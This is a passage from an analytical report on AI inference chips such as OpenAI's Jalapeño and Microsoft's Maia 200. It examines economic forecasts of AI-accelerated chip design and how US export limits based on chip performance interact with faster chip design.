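The numbers in the last column are huge because they compare the systems at a speed where one is near its limit. An operator can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 could give each user at most 169 tokens per second, and at that speed it produced only 118 tokens per second per kilowatt in total, while Jalapeño produced 12,258. Almost any ratio is possible near such a limit, so the peak figures of 1.5 to 1.9 are a better guide to the computing power gained. The ratios in the last column matter for products that need very fast answers.

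OpenAI calculated these results from each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in the tests, so OpenAI may have understated the chip's lead. The calculation also leaves out host computers and network switches, which are a large part of the 160 kilowatts that 128 chips need. Shan and colleagues counted the power of the whole installation and still found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost all scenarios.

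SemiAnalysis has several reservations, however. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis's staff verified runs in the laboratory but didn't run the full set of benchmarks. Every request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which is an easy case to tune for. The models were also smaller and older than the best open ones. SemiAnalysis prefers its newer test, AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of coding agents, but OpenAI had no AgentX results to show. Nvidia points out that the older test is now in "maintenance mode" because it no longer represents typical use.

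Blackwell is also the wrong chip to compare with Jalapeño, which uses the same generation of memory as Rubin. Jalapeño performs better than Rubin per megawatt but not per dollar. However, only Rubin's results include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Shan and colleagues say speculative decoding cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five.

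The size of Jalapeño's lead over Rubin is uncertain. The cloud company CoreWeave advertised ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from Blackwell, nearly twice the advantage that Shan and colleagues found. Nvidia has since reported that Rubin reaches up to 30 times the GB300's throughput on AgentX at 160 tokens per second per user, a result SemiAnalysis has yet to review. This comparison also uses a single speed, and nobody has published the same test for Jalapeño, so it doesn't show which chip is better. Most Jalapeños will arrive at the end of 2027, and Nvidia plans to be selling Rubin Ultra by then.

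Some of Jalapeño's efficiency seems to come from specialisation. Its B0 stepping has a peak of 13.4 petaflops at 700 watts, and one Rubin die has 17.5 at 900 to 1,150 watts, so the two do about the same arithmetic per watt when Rubin runs at its most efficient setting. Jalapeño saves power mainly in moving data. Each group of cores has its own nearby slice of memory, and the on-chip network is simpler than a GPU's. This works because programmers know in advance where a language model's weights and saved keys and values will be.

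### Other custom chips

Microsoft reports smaller gains for Maia 200. Xu and colleagues say that it costs 30 percent less to own and run, and uses 15 percent less energy, than any other accelerator in Microsoft's fleet. They cite internal data and don't name the other chips or the workloads. If the figures are right, Microsoft gets about 1.4 times as much work per dollar but only 1.2 times as much per unit of energy. The gap would make sense if part of the saving came from avoiding another firm's profit margin. Xu and colleagues also say that Maia 200 is in production use. Unless the volumes are small, that is hard to reconcile with Shan and colleagues' remark that Microsoft's chip programme has not got off the ground.

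EdgeALM is narrower, designed for audio language models. These spend much of their time on matrix multiplication, as other language models do, but they also use convolutions to process sound. Yang and colleagues gave each operation its own engine so that both can run at once. The accelerator draws 26 watts on average and handles models of up to 13 billion parameters. It also runs text-only models, because an audio model has a language model at its core. A chip designed for one class of model can easily end up fairly general if that class has much in common with others.

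### The limit set by memory

To generate one token for one user, an accelerator has to read all the weights that the model uses for that token, and it uses each of them only once. The speed therefore can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the amount of data read:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / bytes read per token

If a model reads 20 gigabytes from memory per token, one Jalapeño chip, with 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, could generate at most 770 tokens per second. One Maia 200, with 7 terabytes per second, could generate at most 350. Both are custom inference chips made on TSMC's 3 nm process, and much of the difference comes from Jalapeño's newer memory, HBM4, which Nvidia and AMD also buy. Serving many users together increases total throughput because they share the weights, but the chip must still read each user's saved keys and values separately.

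A specialised design can use more of the available memory bandwidth. EdgeALM uses 94 percent of its bandwidth on average, compared with about 75 percent for an earlier FPGA accelerator. That is a gain of about a quarter, but later designs can gain at most another 6 percent by using more of their bandwidth.

Designers can also fit a chip's arithmetic hardware to the limits of its memory, as Wu, Xiao and colleagues do in *Combating the Memory Walls*. In long agent sessions, a single user's keys and values can take up 39 gigabytes, so the accelerator has room for only a few users at a time and the matrices it multiplies become long and thin. A square grid of 64 by 64 multipliers sits mostly idle on such matrices, so Wu and colleagues arrange the same 4,096 multipliers as 8 by 512. Together with more compact number formats and built-in support for an efficient form of attention, this gives up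 to 2.23 times the throughput of Nvidia's A100 with equal multipliers and memory, so the gain comes from the design alone. That figure is a best case, and the A100 dates from 2020.

A more radical option is to keep the whole model on the chip. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, more than a thousand times Jalapeño's. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists drawbacks, including the need for a liquid-cooled chassis that draws 23 to 25 kilowatts and a compiler that maps each model onto the wafer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, needs about 500 gigabytes, which would fill more than eleven wafers. Memory therefore limits some designs less than others, but avoiding the limit takes a lot of hardware and power.

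### Why fast designers still build general chips

Jalapeño's designers had AI tools and a short schedule, and they still chose a general inference chip. Shan and colleagues say it is not only for OpenAI's models, contrary to the common description. It stays efficient on smaller matrices than Google's TPU does, and OpenAI's engineers used Codex to get the video game *Doom* running on it. Microsoft made a similar choice with Maia 200, which Xu and colleagues describe as "not overspecialized". Both firms gave up efficient training, but neither designed its chip around a particular model.

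This doesn't refute *Redwood*, since OpenAI designed Jalapeño with the AI of 2025 and nobody can yet get from specification to manufactured accelerator in weeks. But OpenAI chose a general chip mainly because the mix of work changes during the day, and faster design wouldn't change that. Reading a prompt mostly needs arithmetic, while generating the answer mostly needs memory bandwidth, so an operator could buy a different chip for each. Suppose each specialised chip does 1.3 times as much of its own kind of work as a general chip and none of the other kind. When the work divides evenly, 50 of each do as much as 130 general chips. If one kind grows to 65 percent of the work, the 50 chips that handle it become the bottleneck, and the fleet does only as much as 100 general chips.

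Li (2026), in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, expects autonomous design to give customers chips for particular models, workloads and even agent workflows. Li works for Nova Silicon, a start-up in this business, and gives no results. The more finely an operator divides a fleet among specialised chips, the more often some of them will sit idle, even if the designs were cheap. Microsoft's cheaper compromise is to give Maia 200 separate power controls for arithmetic and memory, which let the company set up the same chip for either processing prompts or generating answers.

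Narrow chips make more sense when demand is large and steady. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that custom chips do better on stable, high-volume work, while GPUs remain the default for training and for smaller or changing workloads. It also lists Tesla's Dojo, which the company wound down in 2025, among the failures of specialisation. TechInsights notes that business customers often build their products around a specific model, which then has to stay in service for a long time. A chip for one such model could be profitable if its customers kept using the model for three years or more after the chip arrived, but a developer would have to be very sure they would before ordering 25,000 chips.

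## Forecasts in which AI designs the chips that improve AI

Better AI could design better chips, and better chips would make AI cheaper to run and let developers train more capable models. Some investors already back this loop as a business. Sequoia Capital promotes the start-up Ricursive, whose two founders helped create AlphaChip and now want AI to design the chips that speed up AI. The founders call chip design the bottleneck for AI. At present wafers, packaging and memory limit AI more, but most forecasts of the loop concern a later period when AI does much of the research on chips.

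Such a loop doesn't have to speed up. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the extra AI labour only keeps progress going. The forecasts therefore depend mostly on how quickly chip research gets harder and how much of it AI can do.

### Three loops with different delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill work with Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data behind AI. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by doing all the thinking that researchers now do at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML (the Dutch maker of lithography machines) and similar firms. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories to produce more chips.

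Each loop has a delay before an improvement feeds back into AI. The delay is shortest for software, because training a leading model takes about three months, while new factories take years. A factory can start on a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many of the new chips as there are old ones would take about a year. They base this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling every 12 months. The estimate looks reasonable, if a little short, given that Nvidia's Rubin took ten months to get from tape-out to first shipments. Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, argues that the time from tape-out to mass production determines how strong the loop from chips to better chips can be.

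AI will probably also automate software before the other two. AI companies have direct access to their own engineers' work, whereas much knowledge about chips passes from master to apprentice at other firms, and hardware experiments take place in the physical world. In one of the Forethought scenarios, software advances rapidly by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows, and further gains then require better chips and more of them.

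### What r measures

A companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), examines whether each loop would speed up once AI does all the work. The answer depends on r, the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research ever done on the problem, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 people would. If cumulative input grows by g percent a year, the technology improves by r × g percent a year.

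When r is above 1, a doubling of research more than doubles the technology, which then supplies more than enough AI labour for the next doubling. Suppose the amount of AI research rises in proportion to the quality of chips, with no delays. Each doubling of chip quality then takes this fraction of the time the previous one took:

2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 each doubling takes as long as the last, so progress is steady. At r = 0.5 each takes twice as long as the last. At r = 4 each takes 59 percent as long, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 7, 4 and 2.5 months. Those intervals are shorter than the time a new chip spends in manufacturing and qualification, so the formula can't hold for long unless AI shortens those stages too.

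The parameter r is easy to misread. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that a doubling of investment in chips has brought five times the computing power, but the underlying figure is five doublings, or 32 times.

### From five to four

The estimate of r for chips starts from history and then goes through several adjustments.

| Step in the estimate | r | Basis |
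|---|---|---|
| All inputs to hardware research | about 5 | Historical data on computation per dollar |
| Only the thinking, taken as 60% of inputs | about 3 | Assumption |
| Better chips also allow more capable models | about 6 | Davidson's earlier estimate, at its cautious end |
| The easiest improvements are used up | about 4 | Judgement |
| Current chip technology nears its limits | lower, but "comfortably above 1" | Deference to hardware experts |

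The rise from 3 to 6 comes from treating a doubling of chip quality as two doublings of research labour. With chips twice as good, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers, which is the first doubling. The developer can also train a larger model, and Davidson estimates that doubling the size of training doubles the useful work per computation once or twice. Counting it once gives the second doubling.

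From this chain, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the chip technology loop alone would sustain accelerating progress at very roughly 65 percent. They give 50 percent for software, where they think r is around 1, and 80 percent for chip production. Loops that run together are stronger because their values of r add up, so the estimate rises to 75 percent for software and chip technology combined and 90 percent for all three. These estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues describe the work as a rough note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods.

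Only the first figure in the table comes from data. Its source is Davidson's 2023 model, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, which simulates software research, hardware research and spending on training. The model's data on past hardware research come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that the research effort behind Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That is 6.8 percent a year, while transistor counts grew 35 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives 5.1, close to Davidson's figure, but both use the same research data, so neither confirms the other. The result also depends on which firms are counted, and across the paper's variants r would range from 2.6, with Intel alone, to 7.3, with a narrow definition of semiconductor research.

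### How much automation would cause an explosion

The 2025 analysis starts from full automation, which is a long way off. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines how much partial automation would be enough for "explosive" growth, which keeps accelerating until output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. In reality, growth would stop at some limit. The model assumes that AI does a share of the tasks in each kind of research and in ordinary production. Better chips and software make AI labour more plentiful, and higher output pays for more of it.

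A simplified form of the condition, which reproduces the main thresholds, is:

a_H/β_H + a_S/β_S + a_Y + a_A/(β_A × ℓ) > 1

The four values of a are the shares of tasks that AI does in hardware research (H), software research (S), the production of goods and services (Y) and all other research (A). Each β measures how fast research in its field gets harder. If a technology improves by 1 percent, the same research effort yields β percent less progress, so r is 1/β. The last symbol, ℓ, is labour's share of national income.

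The condition adds up the effects of a 1 percent increase in AI labour. Hardware research gets a_H percent more input, which eventually makes chips a_H/β_H percent better, and the other terms work the same way. If the improvements together increase AI labour by more than another 1 percent, each round of growth is bigger than the last.

Bloom and colleagues' data give a β_H of 0.2, so automating hardware research has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The model uses a β_S of about 1, based on the history of language models, which gives software research a weight of about 1. Production also has a weight of 1. Other research has a weight of 0.5, based on the economy-wide estimate of 3.4 for β_A and a labour share of 60 percent.

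If AI automated only hardware research, the threshold would be 20 percent of tasks. It would fall to about 17 percent if AI automated the same share of hardware and software research, and to about 13 percent if it automated the same share of tasks everywhere. Hardware matters most because chips have kept improving so fast for each extra unit of research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in production, but the condition gives a factor of five.

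Below the threshold, automation still raises growth, and by more with each extra percentage point. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Just above the threshold, however, the explosion could take many decades, so it would not necessarily follow soon after AI reached 13 percent automation.

They also ran a simulation that reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, within six years. It assumes that AI fully automates software research and does 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1, hardware 0.25 and the rest about 0.08, for a total of 1.33. Software alone reaches the threshold of 1, and hardware supplies most of the excess. The outcome is therefore sensitive to the value of r for software, which is poorly known. The 2025 note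 gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range, and at 0.5 the total would be 0.83, too low for an explosion.

### Forecasts that leave chip design in the background

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, also includes hardware research, but AI affects it only indirectly. Its equation for chips is:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

H is the computation a dollar of hardware can do in a year, and I is spending on hardware research. The parameter θ sets how productive that spending is, φ how much harder progress gets as chips improve, and λ how much is gained from spending more at once. Automation makes the economy richer, which allows more spending on research, and that spending improves chips. The equation treats a dollar spent on an AI designer the same as a dollar spent on a human one, so a user who expects AI to transform chip design would have to represent that with a higher θ.

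*GATE* includes several factors that slow the loop. Better hardware benefits only newly bought chips, unlike better software, which improves every chip in use. Costs rise steeply when the economy expands its computing power quickly, and progress slows as chips approach physical limits. But in the model, an imaginary planner with good foresight decides how much to invest, and real firms would probably be more hesitant.

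80,000 Hours contrasts this model with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In such scenarios, AI improves its own software so fast that an intelligence explosion takes 3 to 12 months, and chips and robots become important only afterwards. Forecasters closer to *GATE* expect acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven by chips and robots. Chip design is not the main driver in either case, because it becomes important only late in the fast scenarios and is one of many things a growing economy spends money on in the slow ones.

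| Forecast | How AI improves chips | Taken from data | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues (2025) | AI does all the thinking in chip research | r of about 5 for past hardware research | 60% of research is thinking; later adjustments are judgements | About 65% chance that chip technology alone sustains acceleration |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | AI does a share of the tasks in each sector | β of 0.2 for hardware and about 1 for software; labour share | AI can make up for scarce human work; no task blocks the rest | Explosion above 13% automation everywhere |
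| *GATE* | A richer economy pays for more chip research | Today's cost of computing | Research spending improves chips; a planner invests well | Depends on the user's settings |

### Whose research the data cover

The figure of 0.2 describes chip research in general, most of which may not be design. Bloom and colleagues added up research at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment, and measured progress by the number of transistors per chip. That number rises mainly because manufacturers learn to make transistors smaller. A design that multiplies matrices more efficiently on the same manufacturing process may not raise it at all.

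The blog Nintil analysed the same data but separated firms that make chips from firms that design them. Between 1995 and 2015, research at TSMC and its equipment suppliers grew about eightfold after adjusting for wages. Nintil compares this with a 404-fold rise in transistors, calculated by compounding 35 percent a year, although a strict doubling every two years would give 1,024-fold. With either figure, r for manufacturing research is about 3. Manufacturing can therefore explain much of the strong historical return on its own. Nobody has published a similar series for design on a fixed manufacturing process, so the return to the design work done by agents such as Verkor's is unknown.

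The data also understate the growth in research input, because computers have been helping to design computers for decades. Bloom and colleagues convert research spending into a number of researchers, which counts the money spent on computers but not the improvement in those computers. If computers had done 10 percent of hardware research throughout and improved by 35 percent a year, the true research input would have grown by 0.9 × 6.8 + 0.1 × 35 = 9.6 percent a year instead of 6.8. This would raise β_H from 0.2 to 0.27 and the threshold for hardware research alone from 20 to 27 percent, though computers would already have been doing 10 of those 27 percentage points.

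The 2025 estimate of r stays above 1 even if thinking makes up much less of research than the assumed 60 percent. That share could well be too high, because TSMC has to run test wafers and ASML has to build prototypes. Halving it to 30 percent would cut r from 4 to 2, and it would have to fall below 15 percent to bring r under 1. This holds only if extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, which is the weakest point in the forecasts.

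### When one task holds up the others

The 2026 model combines tasks with a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas. If AI does a share a of the tasks and people do the rest, research input is:

(AI labour)^a × (human labour)^(1 − a)

If *a* is 20 percent and the number of human researchers stays the same, a thousandfold increase in AI labour makes research input about four times as large, and a millionfold increase makes it about 16 times as large. Research input can keep growing without limit as AI labour increases. By contrast, under Amdahl's law, where every task has to be finished, automating 20 percent of the work can make a project at most 1.25 times as fast.

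Chip research probably follows Amdahl's law more closely than the Cobb-Douglas formula. Nvidia's system for porting standard cells now does 80 engineer-months of work overnight. Once the library is finished, the engineers go on to verification, which hasn't become any faster. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, running the system on a thousand times as many GPUs would still continue to advance the next chip.

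The chip companies describe their own work in similar terms. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* says agents sort through and resolve problems faster, but that every AI-enabled workflow must still pass strict validation. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says there is "a considerable distance" between helping a junior engineer and designing the next GPU, and praises Nvidia's Bill Dally for tempering expectations. Both describe current tools, so neither rules out the loop, but they suggest that automating the first 20 percent of tasks won't make up for the other 80 percent.

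The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have made this objection in general form. They argue that as AI workers become plentiful, each extra one adds less because the tasks that only people can do limit total output, so growth caused by AI tapers off. In their column, Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important and say that the 13 percent threshold leaves them out. The six-year simulation also leaves them out. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the slowdown. Under Amdahl's law, automating half of a project makes it at most twice as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it at most ten times as fast, so the acceleration lasts only as long as AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. The forecast then depends on how quickly AI learns the hardest parts of chip research, a rate that the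 model takes as given.

### What counts as an automated task

The column describes *a*, the share of automated tasks in the formula, as observable, but the available measurements don't correspond to it. Park and colleagues' agent completed 71.6 percent of the tasks logged in their first encryption-chip project, yet the developer reviewed all its work. The automated share in that project was close to zero if a task counts as automated only when no person has to spend time on it, but far above every threshold in the model if help with the task is enough.

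A benchmark score is no better as a measure. An agent that passes a quarter of its tests hasn't automated a quarter of the work if an engineer has to find out which results are correct. The tasks also need to be weighted by cost. Porting cell libraries is among the most fully automated tasks in the industry, but if it accounts for 1 percent of the cost of hardware research, it adds only one percentage point to a_H.

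Conventional design software raises the same difficulty. For decades it has placed and routed most of the gates on chips, running on computers that kept improving. If that had amounted to automating 20 percent of hardware research in the model's sense, chip progress should have exploded long ago. Either the true share was much smaller or bottlenecks slowed the feedback loop. In both cases, a firm could automate many design jobs without coming close to explosive progress.

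### How much better chips can get

Physical limits determine how long any acceleration could last. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures chip efficiency in arithmetic operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³. The note adopts Epoch AI's estimate that present kinds of technology leave room for a 200-fold improvement, usually rounded down to 100-fold.

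A more distant limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one must erase at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times the current figure. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in theory exceed this limit.

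The allowance for intermediate steps is optimistic about how efficient future chips could be. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier forms 64 partial products and adds them up, discarding many bits in the process. If a practical circuit erased 1,000 bits per operation, the room for improvement would shrink from three million-fold to 30,000-fold. The calculation also covers only arithmetic, although AI accelerators spend much of their energy moving data.

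The nearer limit is more relevant to AI-automated design. A 200-fold improvement is between seven and eight doublings, which would take about 15 years at one doubling every two years. If r were 4, the first doubling took two years and there were no delays, they would take just under five years. Under the formula, the rest of the millionfold improvement would follow in about a month, which no factory could keep up with. It would also require different devices. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicts that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, and Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* notes that by some measures progress has already stalled.

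According to the 2025 analysis, energy captured on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much chip production, but Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will restrict production much sooner. They think expanded manufacturing alone is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. Better chip designs wouldn't ease that shortage, though capable robots would.

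### If AI automates only design

The forecasts include process research and lithography in chip technology, whereas current AI agents work on design. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix. A foundry can often start making a new design immediately, but an improvement to ASML's machines takes effect only after new machines are built and installed. Design is therefore the part of the loop with the shortest delay, so it makes sense to consider its effect separately.

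Automating design alone could be enough if design has a β of 0.2. The condition requires AI to do 20 percent of hardware research, and design probably makes up more than that. In the data that Nintil examined, the chip designers Qualcomm and Broadcom each spent more on research than TSMC did. But the β of 0.2 comes largely from shrinking transistors and may not apply to design. If design got harder as fast as software research does, with a β of 1, its weight would fall from 5 to 1, and AI would have to automate all of design to reach the threshold through design alone. The threshold for design and software together would rise from 17 to 50 percent. The threshold for automating the same share of design, software and everything else except process research would rise from 13 to 29 percent.

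Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) summarises interviews in which hardware experts directly estimated the gains from better chip design. They thought that an AI chip designer working 100 times as fast as people might raise computation per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times within a year, and that a perfect GPU design might raise it by 10 to 100 times or more. Forethought calculates that the first gain would mean hardware progress at 2 to 4 times the usual pace, and the second, if that gain took two years, 4 to 14 times.

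Those conversions are imprecise. If a tenfold gain over two years is 4 times the usual pace, a 100-fold gain over the same period is 8 times, not 14, because it is exactly twice as many doublings. If computation per dollar normally doubles every two years, the fast designer would speed up progress to 1.2 to 4 times the usual pace, and the perfect design to 3.3 to 6.6 times. A year is also barely enough time to get a finished design to customers.

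Even at the higher figures for the fast designer, AI as a whole would speed up much less than chips would. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. Better chips would supply half a doubling at their usual pace of improvement, and the rest comes from better algorithms and more spending on hardware. If AI made chips improve twice as fast, effective compute would grow by 3.8 doublings a year, or 15 percent faster. If chips improved four times as fast, it would grow about 45 percent faster.

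That would be a large change, but it would end when designers ran out of improvements to make on the available manufacturing process. If a perfect design were 10 to 100 times as good as today's, it would be only three to seven doublings away, and AI working at four times the usual pace would reach it in about two to three years. After that, chips could improve only as fast as manufacturing does, and TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new process and bring it to high-volume production.

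## Export limits based on chip performance

Faster chip design could weaken export controls even if it never causes progress to accelerate. The United States uses fixed performance limits to control exports of accelerators, and a firm can respond to a new limit by designing a chip that stays below it. If AI helps firms do this faster, more computing power might reach the restricted country before the government changes the limit again. How much more depends on what the limits measure and how quickly firms and the government have responded to each other so far.

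### How US rules decide which chips to control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of controlled products. Advanced chips come under entry 3A090, and the version of that entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) relies on two quantities. One is total processing performance:

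TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chipmakers count that as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. In practice, an exporter therefore multiplies the advertised operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Gains from skipping zeros in the data don't count.

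The other quantity is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processes, count towards the area. Without a density limit, a buyer could replace one controlled chip with three small ones, each with a third of its TPP.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
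|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip belongs to a tier if it fits either of that tier's rows. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. For some lower-tier chips, an exporter can notify BIS instead of applying for a licence.

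OpenAI's Jalapeño, a current accelerator, is far above these limits. Its B0 stepping has a peak of 13.4 petaflops at 4 bits, or 13,400 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 13,400 × 4 = 53,600, about 11 times the limit of 4,800. If only the main die of roughly 800 square millimetres counts, its performance density is about 67, also about 11 times the limit. The same rules would apply to a design that is 10 percent better or worse.

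Two limits on memory are also in force. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package or stack. It added this control in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The other limit, from January 2026, applies to the total memory bandwidth of chips that firms seek a licence to export to China.

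### Three rounds of rules and chips

On 7 October 2022, BIS introduced the first of these controls. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip reached the equivalent of 4,800 on the current TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. A month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800, an A100 with its connection to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 that also had a slower connection. Both kept nearly all the arithmetic performance of the originals.

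On 17 October 2023, BIS released a revised rule that replaced the old conditions with simpler ones (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule dropped connection speed as a criterion, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences, and it added performance density. Reports of Nvidia's next China product, the H20, appeared within weeks, and distributors could order it from about February 2024. The H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's, but more memory bandwidth.

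In April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. It did not publish a new rule. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. By July, the government had said it would grant licences after all.

Policy then reversed. On 8 December 2025, according to a summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to export these chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a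 total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832, which is 6.7 times the H20's. Before October 2023, the H800 offered about the same TPP as the H200.

The January rule also makes it hard to design a new chip for the Chinese market. According to its summary, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The required certifications don't include this condition, but exporters must certify that the total TPP of a product shipped to China doesn't exceed half the TPP of the same product shipped to American customers. This has much the same effect, because a chip made only for China would have no American sales and therefore a quota of zero. An American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

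The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls again in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies there, and restricted the supply of computing power to Chinese firms from data centres abroad. In early December, the US government still considered H200 sales to China case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress may soon narrow what BIS can approve. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

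### How much time a faster designer gains

A product that complies with a rule can stay on sale until the government changes the rule. If the government takes R months to do that, and the firm takes D months to bring out the product, then:

time on sale = R − D

| Rule | Product | Months until the product (D) | Months until the next restriction (R) | Months on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
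| October 2022 | H800 | 5.5 | 12 | 7 |
| October 2023 | H20 | 3.5 | 18 | 14 |

The one-month figure for the A800 is misleadingly short, because Nvidia had known since late August 2022 that it would need licences for the A100 and H100, and it began producing the A800 before BIS published the rule. Counting from August makes both D and R longer by the same amount, though, so the A800 still had about 11 months on sale.

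In every case the government was much slower than Nvidia. But all three products were modified versions of chips Nvidia already made, so AI could have saved little design time. Halving D for the H20 would have given Nvidia less than two months on top of 14.

Faster design matters more for a chip that starts from a new architecture. OpenAI spent nine months designing Jalapeño, and Nvidia's Rubin took ten months from tape-out to first shipments. A chip that took as long at each stage would have a D of 19 months, longer than either of the government's past response times, so it would arrive after the rule it was meant to satisfy had changed. If AI halved the design time, D would fall to 14.5 months. The chip would still arrive too late under the shorter response time, but it would have about three months on sale under the longer one. Even with instant design, it would have only two months on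 sale under the shorter response time and eight under the longer.

Those months would also come at the start of production, when output is low. A firm with three months to sell a new chip would therefore export far fewer chips than Nvidia could in 14 months with a modified chip from an existing production line. But the buyer keeps the chips after the rule changes, so even a short period of sales adds to its computing power for years.

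Cheaper design may help such a firm more than faster design does. A chip for a single restricted market has to repay its design cost before the government closes that market. At an illustrative profit of $4,000 per chip, a firm would need to sell 100,000 chips to recover a $400 million design cost. If it had seven months to sell them, as with the H800, it would need to sell about 14,300 a month. If AI cut the design cost to $94 million, as in the earlier example where the cost of masks and other fixed items stays the same, it would need to sell about 3,400 a month. Smaller firms might then find such a chip worth designing.

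However, they would face the same limits as Nvidia. Entry 3A090 explicitly covers custom chips, Google-style tensor processors and reprogrammable chips, and it applies whether a person or an agent wrote the RTL. A small firm also has to pay for wafers months ahead. The charge Nvidia took on the H20 could have bankrupted a start-up, and the risk of another letter like the one in April 2025 makes such an investment hard to justify.

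The government's response time is also partly a matter of choice. After the October 2023 rule, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* cited press reports that BIS would update its controls at least once a year. BIS took longer than that to restrict the H20, but it turned the December 2025 announcement into a rule in only 38 days. The delay therefore comes before drafting, when officials have to notice that a product is a problem and then agree to give up the sales, and faster chip design doesn't speed up either step.

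### Whether TPP still measures what a chip can do

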